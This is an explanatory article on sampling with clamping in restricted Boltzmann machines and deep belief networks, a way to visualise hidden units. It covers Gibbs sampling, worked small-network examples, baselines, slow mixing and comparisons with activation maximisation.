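# Sampling with Clamping: Visualising What a Unit in a Neural Network Has Learned

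## What does it mean to clamp a unit and sample from a network?

Sampling with clamping is a method for finding out what part of a neural network has learned. An experimenter holds one or more units at chosen values, lets the other units vary randomly according to the network's probabilities, and inspects the resulting images or other outputs. If holding a certain unit on repeatedly produces images with a closed loop, the unit probably has something to do with loops. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) applied the method to single hidden units in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They credit the idea to 2006 experiments in which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues fixed a class label and generated handwritten digits of that class. The method is hard to interpret because hundreds or thousands of other units also contribute to each image, and the image doesn't show which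 parts are due to the unit under study.

### Units, layers and generative models

A neural network consists of units, each of which holds a number called its activation. To compute it, a unit multiplies each activation it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the products and a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. This is often the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Most networks arrange their units in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the hidden layers come after it. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does its task well. The pattern a hidden unit ends up responding to, called its feature, is a by-product of training that nobody assigned, so people need methods for finding out what it is.

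A convolutional network, a design made for images, uses fewer weights because it applies the same filter at every position in the image. A filter is a small grid of weights, perhaps five by five. Applying it across the image produces a map of activations that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. In such a network, it is convenient to count a filter and its whole map as one unit.

Clamping began with generative models, where "let the rest vary at random" has an exact meaning. A generative model represents a probability distribution over the data, and you can draw new examples from it. Many image networks are instead classifiers, which take an image and return a label. A classifier doesn't represent which images are likely, so you can't draw images from it.

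### Boltzmann machines and Gibbs sampling

The term "clamping" is used with Boltzmann machines, a type of generative network. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) gave a procedure for training them. Each unit is either on or off, and the weighted total it receives determines only the probability that it turns on. Connections are symmetric, with the same weight in both directions. Visible units represent the data, and hidden units represent whatever explains the data.

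Hinton's *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* describes two ways to run such a machine. If a data vector is clamped on the visible units, repeated random updates bring the hidden units to a configuration that interprets the data well. If nothing is clamped, applying the same updates to every unit generates new data. Training measures how often each pair of units is on together in both modes, with training examples as the clamped data, and changes each weight in proportion to the difference. A machine with many hidden units can take a very long time to settle, especially when nothing is clamped.

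The restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) removes all connections within the visible layer and within the hidden layer, and keeps only those between the two. Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gives the standard formulas. Each joint state of the visible units v and hidden units h has an energy,

E(v, h) = −Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

where a and b are the biases and w the weights. The probability of the state is

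p(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h)) / Z

so low energy means high probability. Z is the sum of e^(−E) over every possible state. For 784 pixels and 500 hidden units that is a sum of 2¹²⁸⁴ terms, which no computer can carry out. But the two conditional distributions do not need Z:

p(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ)

p(vᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(aᵢ + Σⱼ hⱼwᵢⱼ)

Once the visible units have values, each term of the energy contains at most one hidden unit, so the hidden units are independent of one another and a program can set them all at once. Likewise, once the hidden units have values, the visible units are independent and can all be set at once.

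Gibbs sampling exploits this. In its general form, it draws from a distribution over many variables by resampling one variable at a time given the current values of all the others. *Restricted Boltzmann Machine and Deep Belief Network* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) sets out this general form step by step. The early draws still depend on the arbitrary starting point, so one discards them. In an RBM, the procedure alternates between whole layers, resampling all the hidden units given the visible ones, then all the visible units given the hidden ones.

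For example, a very small RBM might have two pixels and one hidden unit, with both weights equal to 2, pixel biases of −1 and a hidden bias of −2. When the hidden unit is on, each pixel turns on with probability σ(1), or 0.73; when it is off, the probability is 0.27. The hidden unit turns on with probability σ(2), or 0.88, when both pixels are on, 0.5 when one is on, and 0.12 when neither is. Over a long run, each pixel is on half the time, and the two match in about 61% of draws. Independent pixels would match in 50%, so the hidden unit has captured the pixels' tendency to match.

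If we multiply every weight and bias by five, the pixels match in about 99% of draws, and "both on" is still exactly as probable as "both off". But the hidden unit now switches state only about once every 150 iterations, compared with about once every three in the original network. Someone who watched the scaled network for fifty iterations would probably see a single pattern and might take it for the only one. Mixing is how quickly a chain moves between the different kinds of sample in its distribution. Hinton warns that mixing gets worse as the weights grow during training. Every method that interprets a network from its samples has this problem.

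### Deep belief networks, and why deeper units have no picture

An RBM has one hidden layer. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) introduced a way to train several hidden layers. They trained an RBM on the images, froze its weights, passed every training image up through it, and used the resulting hidden activation probabilities as the data for a second RBM. Repeating this step adds another layer. The resulting stack is a deep belief network (DBN). Its top two layers still form an RBM with two-way connections, which they call an associative memory. In the layers below, generation runs only downwards, and each unit turns on with a probability that depends on the states in the layer above. A separate set of upward connections is used to interpret a given image.

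To draw an image from a DBN, one runs Gibbs sampling in the top two layers until the samples no longer depend on the starting state, then makes a single pass down to the pixels. Only the top two layers need the slow, iterative sampling. An ordinary Boltzmann machine with the same number of layers takes far too long to settle even with an image clamped on it, which had made training deep versions impractical.

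The first hidden layer of such a network is easy to inspect because each unit has one weight per pixel. One can therefore display a unit's weights as an image, with positive weights light and negative weights dark. Hinton recommends doing this throughout training, in grey and on the same scale for every unit, because different scales can be very misleading. The pictures are often easy to interpret. Networks trained on digits tend to learn stroke detectors, as Erhan and colleagues note, and networks trained on patches of natural scenes tend to learn edge detectors.

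Drawing a unit's weights as an image doesn't work in the second hidden layer, because units there have no weights to pixels. Such a unit has, say, 500 weights to first-layer units, which have no spatial order. Shuffling those units along with their weights would leave the network's computation unchanged, so a picture of the 500 numbers would have no meaningful layout. One can instead add up the first-layer pictures, each multiplied by its weight to the deeper unit, and researchers had done so with some success before 2009. Erhan and colleagues object that it is unclear how many first-layer pictures to include, that keeping only the strongest few ignores the rest of the layer, and that the sum leaves out the nonlinear function between the layers. Because of that function, a first-layer unit that is already almost fully on contributes next to nothing more when the stroke it detects gets darker,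 whereas a plain sum of pictures has no such limit.

Two methods get around the obstacle by using the network itself to translate a deep unit into pixels. Activation maximisation uses gradient ascent to search for an input that makes the unit as active as possible. Clamping instead starts at the unit and works down to the pixels.

### Clamping pixels, labels and hidden units

Sampling with clamping always means holding some units at fixed values while the sampler keeps updating the rest. Experiments differ in which units the experimenter fixes and what he or she hopes to learn.

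We clamp the input to infer something about it or to complete it. In the two-pixel network with the smaller weights, if we clamp the first pixel on and leave the second free, the second comes on in 61% of draws instead of 50%. The pixels are not directly connected, so the first affects the second through the hidden unit. We could complete a damaged photograph the same way, by clamping the surviving pixels and sampling the missing ones. The draws follow the conditional distribution, which is the model's distribution restricted to cases that match the clamped values.

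A network can recognise an image by treating the label as the missing part and filling it in. Hinton and colleagues tested their network by passing an image up to the layer below the top, holding the 500 units there at the states they had taken, starting all ten label units at 0.1, and running a few iterations of Gibbs sampling to see which label came on. The error rate was almost one percentage point above the network's best reported rate of 1.25%. They also tried turning on each label in turn, with the 500 units still held, and computing exactly how probable each combination was, which required no sampling at the top. The error was then about half a point above the best rate, and it fell to 1.25% once they also removed the randomness from the upward pass. Sampling noise thus reduced accuracy even in this easy case, where the image is fixed and little besides the label is left to fill in.

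Clamping a label reverses classification by starting from the class and sampling images of it. The experimenter knows what the clamped units stand for and wants to see examples.

We don't know in advance what a hidden unit represents. If we clamp the hidden unit of the two-pixel network on, both pixels come on together in 53% of draws, compared with 30% when nothing is clamped. We could guess from this difference what the unit encodes without looking at the weights. Erhan and colleagues did this with single units of a DBN, modelling the method on the 2006 label experiment.

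### Generating digits from a clamped label

Hinton and colleagues worked with MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, of which 60,000 are for training. Their network had 784 visible units, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, followed by two hidden layers of 500 units each and a top layer of 2,000, with about 1.7 million weights in all. It was not convolutional and used no information about how the pixels were arranged, so training would have gone just as well if the pixels of every image had been scrambled in the same way. Ten label units, one per digit, sat beside the upper layer of 500 and connected to the same 2,000 top units. The labels were part of the top RBM's input during its training, so the network learned a joint distribution of images and labels. Exactly one label unit is on at a time, so clamping the label "3" means fixing all ten units,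 with the one for 3 on and the other nine off.

With label k held on, the sampler alternates between two updates. Write u for the 500 units, t for the 2,000 top units, w for the weights between them, and lₖⱼ for the weight from label k to top unit j. Then

p(tⱼ = 1 | u, k) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ uᵢwᵢⱼ + lₖⱼ)

p(uᵢ = 1 | t) = σ(aᵢ + Σⱼ tⱼwᵢⱼ)

and the label itself never changes. In effect the clamped label adds a constant to the bias of every top unit. Each of those constants competes with input from up to 500 other units, but there are 2,000 of them and they apply at every iteration. When the chain has settled, the states of the 500 units go down through the lower layers in one pass, and an image comes out.

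Hinton and colleagues printed two sets of such images, each with one row per digit and ten images per row. For one set they ran 1,000 iterations of Gibbs sampling between images, long enough for the images in each row to be separate draws from the class. The rows show the variation the model has learned for each digit.

The other set shows intermediate states of the chain. They started from an image of pure noise, in which each pixel was on with probability one half, passed it up to the top layers, and ran the associative memory with the label clamped. Every 20 iterations they made a downward pass to see its current state. The first image in each row comes from the initial state and the last from the state after 180 iterations. Since all ten rows start from noise, the label and the learned weights together must turn one row into a 2 and another into a 7.

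*Explanation of the digit movies*, a web page that accompanies the paper, describes movies of ten runs side by side, one per digit. Each run starts from a random state of the top units and lasts 300 iterations, with a new frame every three iterations. The state gradually settles into what the page calls a free energy ravine. Free energy is a score for a state of the 510 lower units, taken over all possible states of the 2,000 top ones, and a lower score means a more probable state. The states that correspond to well-formed digits lie along the floors of long ravines, and moving along a floor gradually changes the shape of the digit. According to the page, 300 iterations are not quite enough for the model to find the right ravine every time. So if an image drawn with "3" clamped is not a 3, the cause may be that the chain has not run long enough, rather than a problem with the label unit.

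Hinton and colleagues describe the downward pass that generates these pictures as a way to see what the associative memory "has in mind", and add that they do not intend the word "mind" as a metaphor. They take a mental state to be the state of a hypothetical outside world in which the internal representation would be a true perception, and the generated image shows that world. One can set this philosophy aside and still accept their practical claim that generating images from the representations in deep hidden layers makes it possible to interpret them. They list this among the advantages of generative models.

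The pictures support part of this, because they show that the state of a layer several steps away from the pixels can be turned into something a person recognises, which no display of weights at that depth had done. But Hinton and colleagues do not report how many clamped samples show the right digit, and the low error rate is no substitute, because a model can be good at classifying images and still be poor at generating them. The label was also the most favourable case possible, because its meaning was settled before training began and anyone can check whether the row for "3" contains threes. Even there, the label accounts for only part of each image. The slant of the digit and the thickness of the line vary along a row while the label stays fixed, so they must come from the units left free. A reader who knows what a 3 is can easily discount this variation. The meaning of a hidden unit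 is not known in advance, so a slant that recurs in its samples might come from the unit, from handwriting in general, or from a chain that has not yet moved on to different images.

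## How is a hidden unit clamped and sampled, step by step?

To clamp a hidden unit, Erhan and colleagues remove the DBN's layers above the unit's layer, so that this layer becomes the top one. They then run Gibbs sampling in the top two layers with the unit fixed at 1, and generate images from the resulting states, as in the label experiment.

### The algorithm

Number the layers upwards from the pixels, which are layer 0, and suppose we want to study unit i of layer j.

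1. Remove every layer above layer j. Layers j−1 and j now form an RBM at the top of a shorter DBN.
2. Set unit i to 1 and give the other units of layer j random states.
3. Resample all the units of layer j−1 given layer j.
4. Resample all the units of layer j except unit i, given layer j−1. Unit i stays at 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. Erhan and colleagues ran 100 iterations per image.
6. Copy the current state of layer j−1 and sample downwards from it, one layer at a time, until the pixels have values. Save the image.
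7. Go back to step 3, continuing from the state the chain had reached, until there are enough images.

The downward pass in step 6 does not affect the chain. For a unit in the first hidden layer, layer j−1 is the image, so no downward pass is needed.

Step 3 shows exactly what the clamp does. Write u for the units of layer j−1, h for those of layer j, a for the biases of layer j−1 and w for the weights between the two. Then

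p(uₖ = 1 | h) = σ(aₖ + wₖᵢ + Σₘ wₖₘhₘ)

where the sum runs over every unit of layer j except i. As with a clamped label, the unit's weight wₖᵢ simply adds to the bias. A clamped RBM is therefore an ordinary RBM with one hidden unit fewer and a different set of biases. If we clamp the unit at 0 instead, we get the same smaller RBM with its original biases, as if we had deleted the unit.

In a DBN with three hidden layers, the third layer influences which second-layer units turn on together. The algorithm removes the third layer, and with it this influence, when it samples a second-layer unit, so the samples describe the unit within a two-layer model. Keeping the third layer while clamping the same unit might produce different images.

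The network must also still be a generative model. People often turned DBNs into classifiers by adjusting all the weights to predict labels. Erhan and colleagues note that one can't sample from a DBN after this adjustment, so they worked with networks before it.

### The clamped distribution and its mean

The images follow the distribution

pⱼ(x | hᵢ = 1) = Σᵤ p(x | u) p(u | hᵢ = 1)

where x is an image, the sum runs over all states u of layer j−1, and the subscript j is a reminder that the DBN has only its first j layers. The chain supplies draws from p(u | hᵢ = 1) and the downward pass supplies draws from p(x | u).

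Clamping gives the exact conditional distribution in an ordinary Boltzmann machine, but not in every model. *Quantum Boltzmann Machine* (2016) describes a quantum version in which the clamped distribution can differ from the conditional one. The conditional distribution is also hard to sample from in that version.

Erhan and colleagues propose two ways to characterise a unit. One can look at many samples, or one can average them to estimate the mean image,

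E[x | hᵢ = 1] ≈ (1/N) Σₙ x⁽ⁿ⁾

where x⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th of N samples. The mean gives one grey picture per unit, so a single page can show a whole layer. But it keeps only how often each pixel is on, and loses how the pixels vary together. Two pixels that are each on half the time look the same in the mean whether they always come on together or never do. If half of a unit's samples are 0s and half are 1s, the mean is a ring with a bar through it, which the network may never generate. A blurred mean is ambiguous too, since it could come from one shape in varying positions or from several different shapes. A row of individual samples usually settles which it is.

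### A three-pixel example

A network with three pixels and two hidden units is small enough to work out exactly, without sampling. Let every pixel have a bias of −2 and both hidden units, A and B, a bias of −3.5. Unit A has weights (3, 3, 0) to the three pixels and unit B has weights (0, 3, 3), so they share only the middle pixel.

For each setting of A and B, we add up e^(−E) over all eight possible images. The sum factorises into one term per pixel:

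- both off: (1 + e⁻²)³ = 1.463
- A on, B off: e^(−3.5) (1 + e)² (1 + e⁻²) = 0.474
- A off, B on: also 0.474, by symmetry
- both on: e⁻⁷ (1 + e)² (1 + e⁴) = 0.701

These add up to Z = 3.112. When nothing is clamped, B is on with probability (0.474 + 0.701)/3.112, or 0.38. When A is clamped on, only the second and fourth cases remain, and B is on with probability 0.701/(0.474 + 0.701), or 0.60.

A pixel comes on with probability σ(−2) = 0.119 if no active hidden unit connects to it, σ(1) = 0.731 if one does, and σ(4) = 0.982 if both do. The third pixel connects only to B, so with A clamped its mean is 0.597 × 0.731 + 0.403 × 0.119 = 0.48. With nothing clamped it is 0.378 × 0.731 + 0.622 × 0.119 = 0.35. The same arithmetic gives the other means:

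| | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing clamped | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| A clamped at 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| A clamped at 0 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| A set to 1, B drawn as usual | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

Clamping A raises the third pixel from 0.35 to 0.48, even though A has no connection to it. Holding A on makes the middle pixel more likely to be on, which makes B more likely to come on at the next iteration, and B then turns on the third pixel. Someone who saw only the mean image for A might well conclude, wrongly, that A has a weak positive connection to the third pixel.

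The individual samples are somewhat more informative than the mean. With A clamped, all three pixels are on in 34% of images and only the first two in 31%, while no other image reaches 13%. An observer would see two common patterns and could guess that the third pixel is optional. The mean shows that pixel as mid-grey, although it is either on or off in every sample.

### Conditioning and intervention

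In the second row of the table, A is clamped on and everything else settles. This is conditioning, and it shows what the network's images are like when A is on, including whatever usually accompanies A. The fourth row is an intervention on A, because A is on but B keeps the distribution it has when nothing is clamped. Only the pixels, which the network generates from the hidden units, can change in response, and the third pixel stays at 0.35.

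To intervene, we run the chain with nothing clamped. For each image, we set A to 1, leave B as it is, and sample the pixels once. Then we restore A's previous value and let the chain continue. If we held A at 1 and kept iterating, B would respond to the altered pixels and the chain would settle into the conditional distribution. In an RBM, where every connection runs both ways, intervening differs from conditioning only in whether we update the other hidden units using the altered pixels.

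Clamping A raises the middle pixel by 0.38, from 0.50 to 0.88. The intervention raises it by 0.33, so most of the change comes from A's own weight and the remaining 0.05 or so from B.

The intervention isolates what the unit contributes, but it can combine units that the network would almost never turn on together, and the resulting image may look like nothing in the training data. Conditioning avoids such combinations because the other units adjust to the clamp. For the same reason, conditioning can't separate the effects of two units that nearly always turn on together. Clamping either one produces nearly the same images, even if only one has strong weights to the pattern in them.

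### Why clamped samples need a baseline

The mean for A is high at the middle pixel, at 0.88, but that pixel is also the one most often on when nothing is clamped. To find out how much of the 0.88 is due to A, we have to sample the same network unclamped, for the same number of iterations, and look at the difference between the means. Likewise, a row of digits with thick strokes is evidence about a unit only if the strokes are thinner without the clamp. Erhan and colleagues show their clamped samples without unclamped ones beside them.

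Bayes' rule gives the comparison an exact meaning:

p(x | hᵢ = 1) / p(x) = p(hᵢ = 1 | x) / p(hᵢ = 1)

The left side is how many times as often an image appears with the clamp as without it. The right side is how strongly the image turns the unit on, compared with the unit's average. In the example, the image with all three pixels on is 2.45 times as common when we clamp A, and so is the image with only the first two on. The ratio doesn't depend on the third pixel because A doesn't depend on it.

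We can't use these ratios for real images, because a network with 784 pixels will practically never generate the same image twice, which leaves no frequencies to divide. We have to compare something coarser, such as the mean of each pixel or the share of samples that contain a closed loop, and these measures again include the influence of correlated units. For example, the third pixel differs by 0.13 between the clamped mean and the baseline, entirely because of B. A baseline therefore removes what all of the network's images have in common, but not the influence of correlated units.

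It also matters which baseline we choose. The unclamped distribution includes cases where the unit happens to be on, and so

E[x | hᵢ = 1] − E[x] = p(hᵢ = 0) × (E[x | hᵢ = 1] − E[x | hᵢ = 0])

If a unit is on 95% of the time, the mean with the unit clamped at 1 differs from the unclamped mean by only a twentieth of the difference between on and off, so a large effect can look like none. Clamping the unit at 0 as well avoids this problem and takes one more run. In the example, the third pixel is at 0.27 with A off and 0.48 with A on.

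### Choices left to the user

Erhan and colleagues say that the method has essentially no settings to choose except the number of samples. This is true for their case, a single unit with two possible states, if the chain mixes well. In general, the user has to make a few more choices.

In a network with on/off units, the natural value for the clamp is 1. Other RBMs have hidden units that take any real value, or any value from zero upwards, so these units have no single "on" value. *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (Cocco, Monasson and colleagues, 2017) describes how to sample from each kind. Clamping such a unit i at c adds c × wₖᵢ to the bias of each unit k in the layer below. A value far above any the unit reaches on real images forces that layer into states it never had in training, so it is safer to find the unit's range on training images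 first and clamp it near the upper end.

We can also clamp several units at once, and it helps to know how many normally take part in an image. Cocco and colleagues trained an RBM on MNIST with 400 hidden units whose values are zero or greater, and found that each digit strongly activates about 20 of them. A typical unit responds to a stroke, and only about a tenth of the weights are appreciably different from zero. Clamping one unit in such a network therefore fixes one stroke and leaves the rest of the digit to the other units.

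Averaging the pixels with the entire hidden layer held fixed gave almost entirely black and white images, with a little grey along the edges of the digit. The final random choice of pixels therefore adds very little variation, so nearly all the differences between clamped samples from such a network must come from the hidden units left free. Clamping more units reduces the variation but makes it harder to tell which unit produced which effect, and the network may assign some combinations a very low probability.

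We need more samples to detect a smaller effect. In the three-pixel example, if we draw 100 independent images with A clamped and 100 without, the difference at the third pixel has a standard error of about 0.07. The true difference is 0.13, so we could easily miss it. With 400 of each, the standard error drops to 0.035 and the effect is clear. If only the mean matters, we can use fewer samples by averaging the pixels' probabilities at the last step instead of their on/off states. For the third pixel with A clamped, this reduces the number needed by nearly two thirds.

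These figures assume independent samples, but successive states of a chain are not independent. With A clamped, 100 consecutive iterations of the example give about as much information about how often B is on as 40 independent draws would. Sampling once every 100 iterations would be far more cautious than this small network requires, but in a large trained network, 100 iterations may be far too few.

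### Chains that mix slowly

Slow mixing is the most important failure because the samples can still look good. Suppose a unit activates for both 0s and 1s. A chain that starts among the 0s and stays there will produce clean, varied 0s, and we would wrongly conclude that the unit represents only 0s. Erhan and colleagues warn that their method is efficient only when the chain mixes well, which it does not always do.

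Roussel and two colleagues reproduced almost exactly this situation, without a clamp, in *Barriers and Dynamical Paths in Alternating Gibbs Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2021). They trained an RBM on only the 0s and 1s of MNIST. In pictures taken 1,000 iterations apart, each chain kept producing good examples of the digit it started from. The hidden units detect strokes, and 0s and 1s have few strokes in common. To switch digits, many hidden units would have to change in the same iteration, which is very unlikely.

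Roussel and colleagues also analysed simplified models that they could solve mathematically. In these models, the expected wait for a crossing grows exponentially with the number of visible units. Resampling whole layers in turn was no faster, to leading order, than changing one visible unit at a time. Crossings are rare but quick, so the chain spends nearly all its time within one pattern, and a user who watches it sees no gradual drift that would suggest a second pattern exists.

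In *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2024) measured how long the wait can be on three datasets that fall into separate clusters: the 0s and 1s of MNIST, human genetic variants, and simulated states of a magnet. Chains rarely jumped between clusters within 10,000 steps. From the average over 1,000 chains, the researchers estimated that correct sampling would need at least one to ten million steps.

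Mixing is easier with all ten digits because, as Roussel and colleagues explain, the other digits provide intermediate shapes through which a chain can get from 0 to 1. The 2009 experiments on digits used all ten, which counts in their favour. But if the clamped unit is seldom on for the intermediate digits, holding it on makes those digits improbable, and the chain is then unlikely to pass through them. So a chain that mixes well with nothing clamped can mix badly with a particular unit clamped, and we have to check each clamped chain separately.

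Mathematical guarantees exist only for special networks. *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines* (Feng, Guo and Yang, 2026) proves that the number of iterations needed grows slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the network's size, if no weight or bias is negative and all nonzero weights exceed some fixed minimum. The theorem does not cover the three-pixel network, which has negative biases, and trained networks generally have negative weights as well. *A phase transition in sampling from Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2024) studies a family of RBMs with one adjustable parameter, whose value determines whether the time needed grows with the logarithm of the network's size, as a power of the size, or exponentially.

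The training method adds another difficulty. To save time, people usually run only a few Gibbs iterations for each weight update, as Erhan and colleagues did with contrastive divergence. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, confirmed Hinton's warning that mixing gets worse during training, and found that networks trained with few iterations end up with extremely slow chains. According to Béreux and colleagues, such a network can generate convincing images after a short run even though its long-run distribution is quite different from the data. Running a clamped chain for longer then brings the samples closer to the model's distribution, but may make them look less like digits.

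The simplest check is to run many clamped chains from different starting points and see whether they produce the same mixture of patterns. If each chain settles on its own pattern, the chains are stuck. Starting them from varied training images that turn the unit on will probably reveal more of the unit's patterns, but if the chains stay where they started, the share of samples showing each pattern reflects our choice of images rather than the model.

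Parallel tempering is a more thorough remedy. It runs several copies of the network, each with its weights and biases scaled down by a different amount. The copies with small weights move easily between patterns. Occasionally the program proposes swapping the states of two neighbouring copies, and accepts or rejects the swap by a rule that leaves each copy's distribution unchanged. Béreux and colleagues explain that this often works poorly on clustered data, where whole patterns disappear suddenly as the weights shrink and most swaps fail. They instead used copies saved at different stages of training, because patterns separate gradually during training. For the same amount of computation, their version jumped between clusters more often than every other method they tested. With either version, we would have to clamp the unit to the same value in every copy, since otherwise a swap could bring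 in a state that violates the clamp.

Roussel and colleagues added extra moves that resample one hidden unit given the other hidden units, without fixing the pixels in between. One such move can change a large part of the image. The extra moves helped on artificial images of bars and stripes when a penalty during training had made each hidden unit respond to a single bar or stripe. Without the penalty, each unit responded to several, and the moves did not help.

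## How did clamped samples compare with other methods in the first study?

Erhan and colleagues compared clamping with activation maximisation and a weighted sum of first-layer filters, two other ways of picturing a deep unit. On handwritten digits, the three methods gave different pictures of the same units. Clamping produced whole digits, activation maximisation produced sharper pictures that looked like parts of digits, and the weighted sums contained only some pieces of those parts. The researchers had no objective measure of which picture was most accurate, so they compared the pictures by eye.

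### Activation maximisation

The easiest way to see what makes a unit active is to find the training images that activate it most. Erhan and colleagues found this unsatisfactory because one has to decide how many images to keep and then guess what they have in common. It can also be hard to tell which part of an image matters. For example, a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch could be responding to the bird or to the branch (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*).

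Activation maximisation constructs an image instead of looking for an existing one. It treats the pixels as free variables and searches for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the unit's activation for input x, and ‖x‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. For h, Erhan and colleagues used the unit's total input plus its bias, before the logistic function.

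The limit on the norm is necessary because the activation of a first-layer unit is b + w · x, which grows without limit as the contrast of a matching image increases. With the norm fixed, the best input for such a unit is ρw/‖w‖, the unit's own weights rescaled. So the method reproduces the weight pictures that researchers already used for the first layer. Deeper layers have no such formula, so a program has to search for the best input.

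The search uses gradient ascent. To train a network, a program computes how the output changes with each weight. The same calculation can find how a unit's activation changes with each pixel while the weights stay fixed. Each step is

x ← x + η ∂h/∂x

where η is the step size, after which the program rescales x to the norm ρ. Erhan and colleagues set ρ to the average norm of the images in the dataset. They started from random noise, with each pixel drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and stopped when the activation barely increased any more. For each unit they ran the search from nine random starts and kept the result with the highest activation. The best step size turned out to be the same for every unit in a layer, so the method needed little tuning. The basic recipe has lasted: *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) starts from the same objective and the same update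 step, though without the fixed norm.

The search could give pixels values that no real image has. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping digit pixels between 0 and 1, but the pictures got worse. They argued that a picture meant to work like a filter need not be a possible image. Negative values are also useful because they mark places where ink would lower the unit's activation. A clamped mean can't show this, because a pixel close to 0 may mean that the unit suppresses ink there or that digits never have ink there.

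### Adding up first-layer filters

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2008), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, pictured second-layer units by combining the pictures of first-layer ones. If a second-layer unit has weight vₖ to first-layer unit k, and wₖ is the picture of that unit's weights, the result is

Σₖ vₖwₖ

They trained their network on 14-by-14 patches of natural scenes, with a penalty that kept each hidden unit off most of the time. After training, most of the second-layer weights were very small and only a few were large, so a handful of first-layer filters was enough to describe each unit. Some pictures showed edges that lined up end to end, and others showed edges meeting at a corner.

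Lee and colleagues also tested units on actual stimuli. They showed the network pairs of lines meeting at many different angles and recorded which pair activated each unit most. In the four examples they print, the unit responded most when the lines matched its strongest first-layer filters. This is better evidence than a picture that merely looks reasonable, but it covers only units with a few dominant weights.

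Erhan and colleagues describe no such penalty for their own DBN. For each unit, they kept the 100 most strongly connected filters because that number gave the best-looking pictures. With so many filters contributing, a unit can't be described as a short list of parts.

The weighted sum is closely related to activation maximisation. If a second-layer unit's activation is Σₖ vₖσ(wₖ · x), its gradient is

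∂h/∂x = Σₖ vₖ sₖ(1 − sₖ) wₖ, where sₖ = σ(wₖ · x)

This is the same sum with an extra factor sₖ(1 − sₖ) for each first-layer unit. The factor is 0.25 for a unit that is half on and about 0.01 for a unit at 0.99. If no first-layer unit is close to fully on or off, the factors are similar and the gradient points in roughly the same direction as the weighted sum. The weighted sum is then roughly one step of activation maximisation. As the search continues, some first-layer units become almost fully on or off and contribute little to the gradient, so it strengthens other parts of the pattern. This could explain why the weighted sums contained only some of what activation maximisation found, though Erhan and colleagues did not test it.

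### The networks and the images

The digit data consisted of 2.5 million images of 28 by 28 pixels, made by randomly stretching and bending MNIST digits. The other dataset contained 100,000 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, taken from whitened photographs of natural scenes. Whitening filters out most of the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

On each dataset, Erhan and colleagues trained a DBN with three hidden layers and a stacked denoising autoencoder. An autoencoder converts an image into a code, the activations of its hidden layer, and then reconstructs the image from that code. A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged image and has to reconstruct the original. Erhan and colleagues damaged the images by replacing a random subset of pixels with random black or white ones. Copying the input would reproduce the damage, so the network has to learn which pixels tend to go together. As with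 RBMs, the codes from one trained autoencoder serve as the data for the next.

Clamping was impossible in the autoencoders. Decoding an image with one hidden unit set to 1 also requires values for all the other hidden units. These can be drawn from a probability distribution in an RBM, but an autoencoder only has functions that convert images into codes and codes into images. Erhan and colleagues mention that the denoising objective is a bound on the likelihood of a certain generative model, but they did not try to sample from that model.

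The first study compared all the methods only on the second layer of the DBNs, with 36 units for digits and 144 for natural patches. It also applied activation maximisation to the third layer and to the autoencoders.

Erhan and colleagues chose settings such as the number of hidden units and the learning rate to minimise classification error on the digits and reconstruction error on the patches. Neither criterion measures how well a network generates samples. This probably matters for clamping in particular, because clamped samples depend on how well the network generates, while activation maximisation uses only the upward computation from image to unit.

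### What the pictures showed

Erhan and colleagues printed rows of clamped samples for six units for each dataset. For natural patches, all the samples in a row showed roughly the same pattern. For digits, each unit had one or two kinds of sample, so the mean of the samples looked like a digit or like two digits on top of each other.

The DBN should generate digits even with nothing clamped, so the samples' resemblance to digits is not evidence about the unit. The number of different digits is more informative, because an unclamped network should generate all ten, and holding one unit on apparently reduced them to one or two. But a stuck chain would also produce only one or two digits, and Erhan and colleagues do not report whether chains from different starts agreed. The rows of samples are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that a single unit selects one or two digits.

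Activation maximisation gave sharper pictures, which Erhan and colleagues found more interesting. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010), a follow-up study using the same method, describes a clear progression for digits: first-layer units detect strokes, second-layer units parts of digits, and third-layer units entire digits. The methods therefore differ most in the second layer, where clamping produced whole digits for units that apparently respond to parts.

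On natural patches, the DBN's second layer contained units that prefer gratings (parallel stripes), while the autoencoder's second and third layers contained units that respond to corners. The lack of corner units in the DBN fits a result from Lee and colleagues, who found that only 2% of second-layer units in an ordinary stack of RBMs responded most strongly to angles between 60 and 120 degrees. When they added their penalty, the figure rose to 17%, and a study of the macaque brain had reported 22% for visual area V2. The two groups used different networks and different methods, so the agreement suggests that the pictures reflect something real about units in ordinary DBNs.

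The first-layer weights of the same DBN showed little sign of this. They looked much less orderly than the autoencoder's, and Erhan and colleagues say they might have dismissed the network as a bad model of natural images if they had looked only at that layer.

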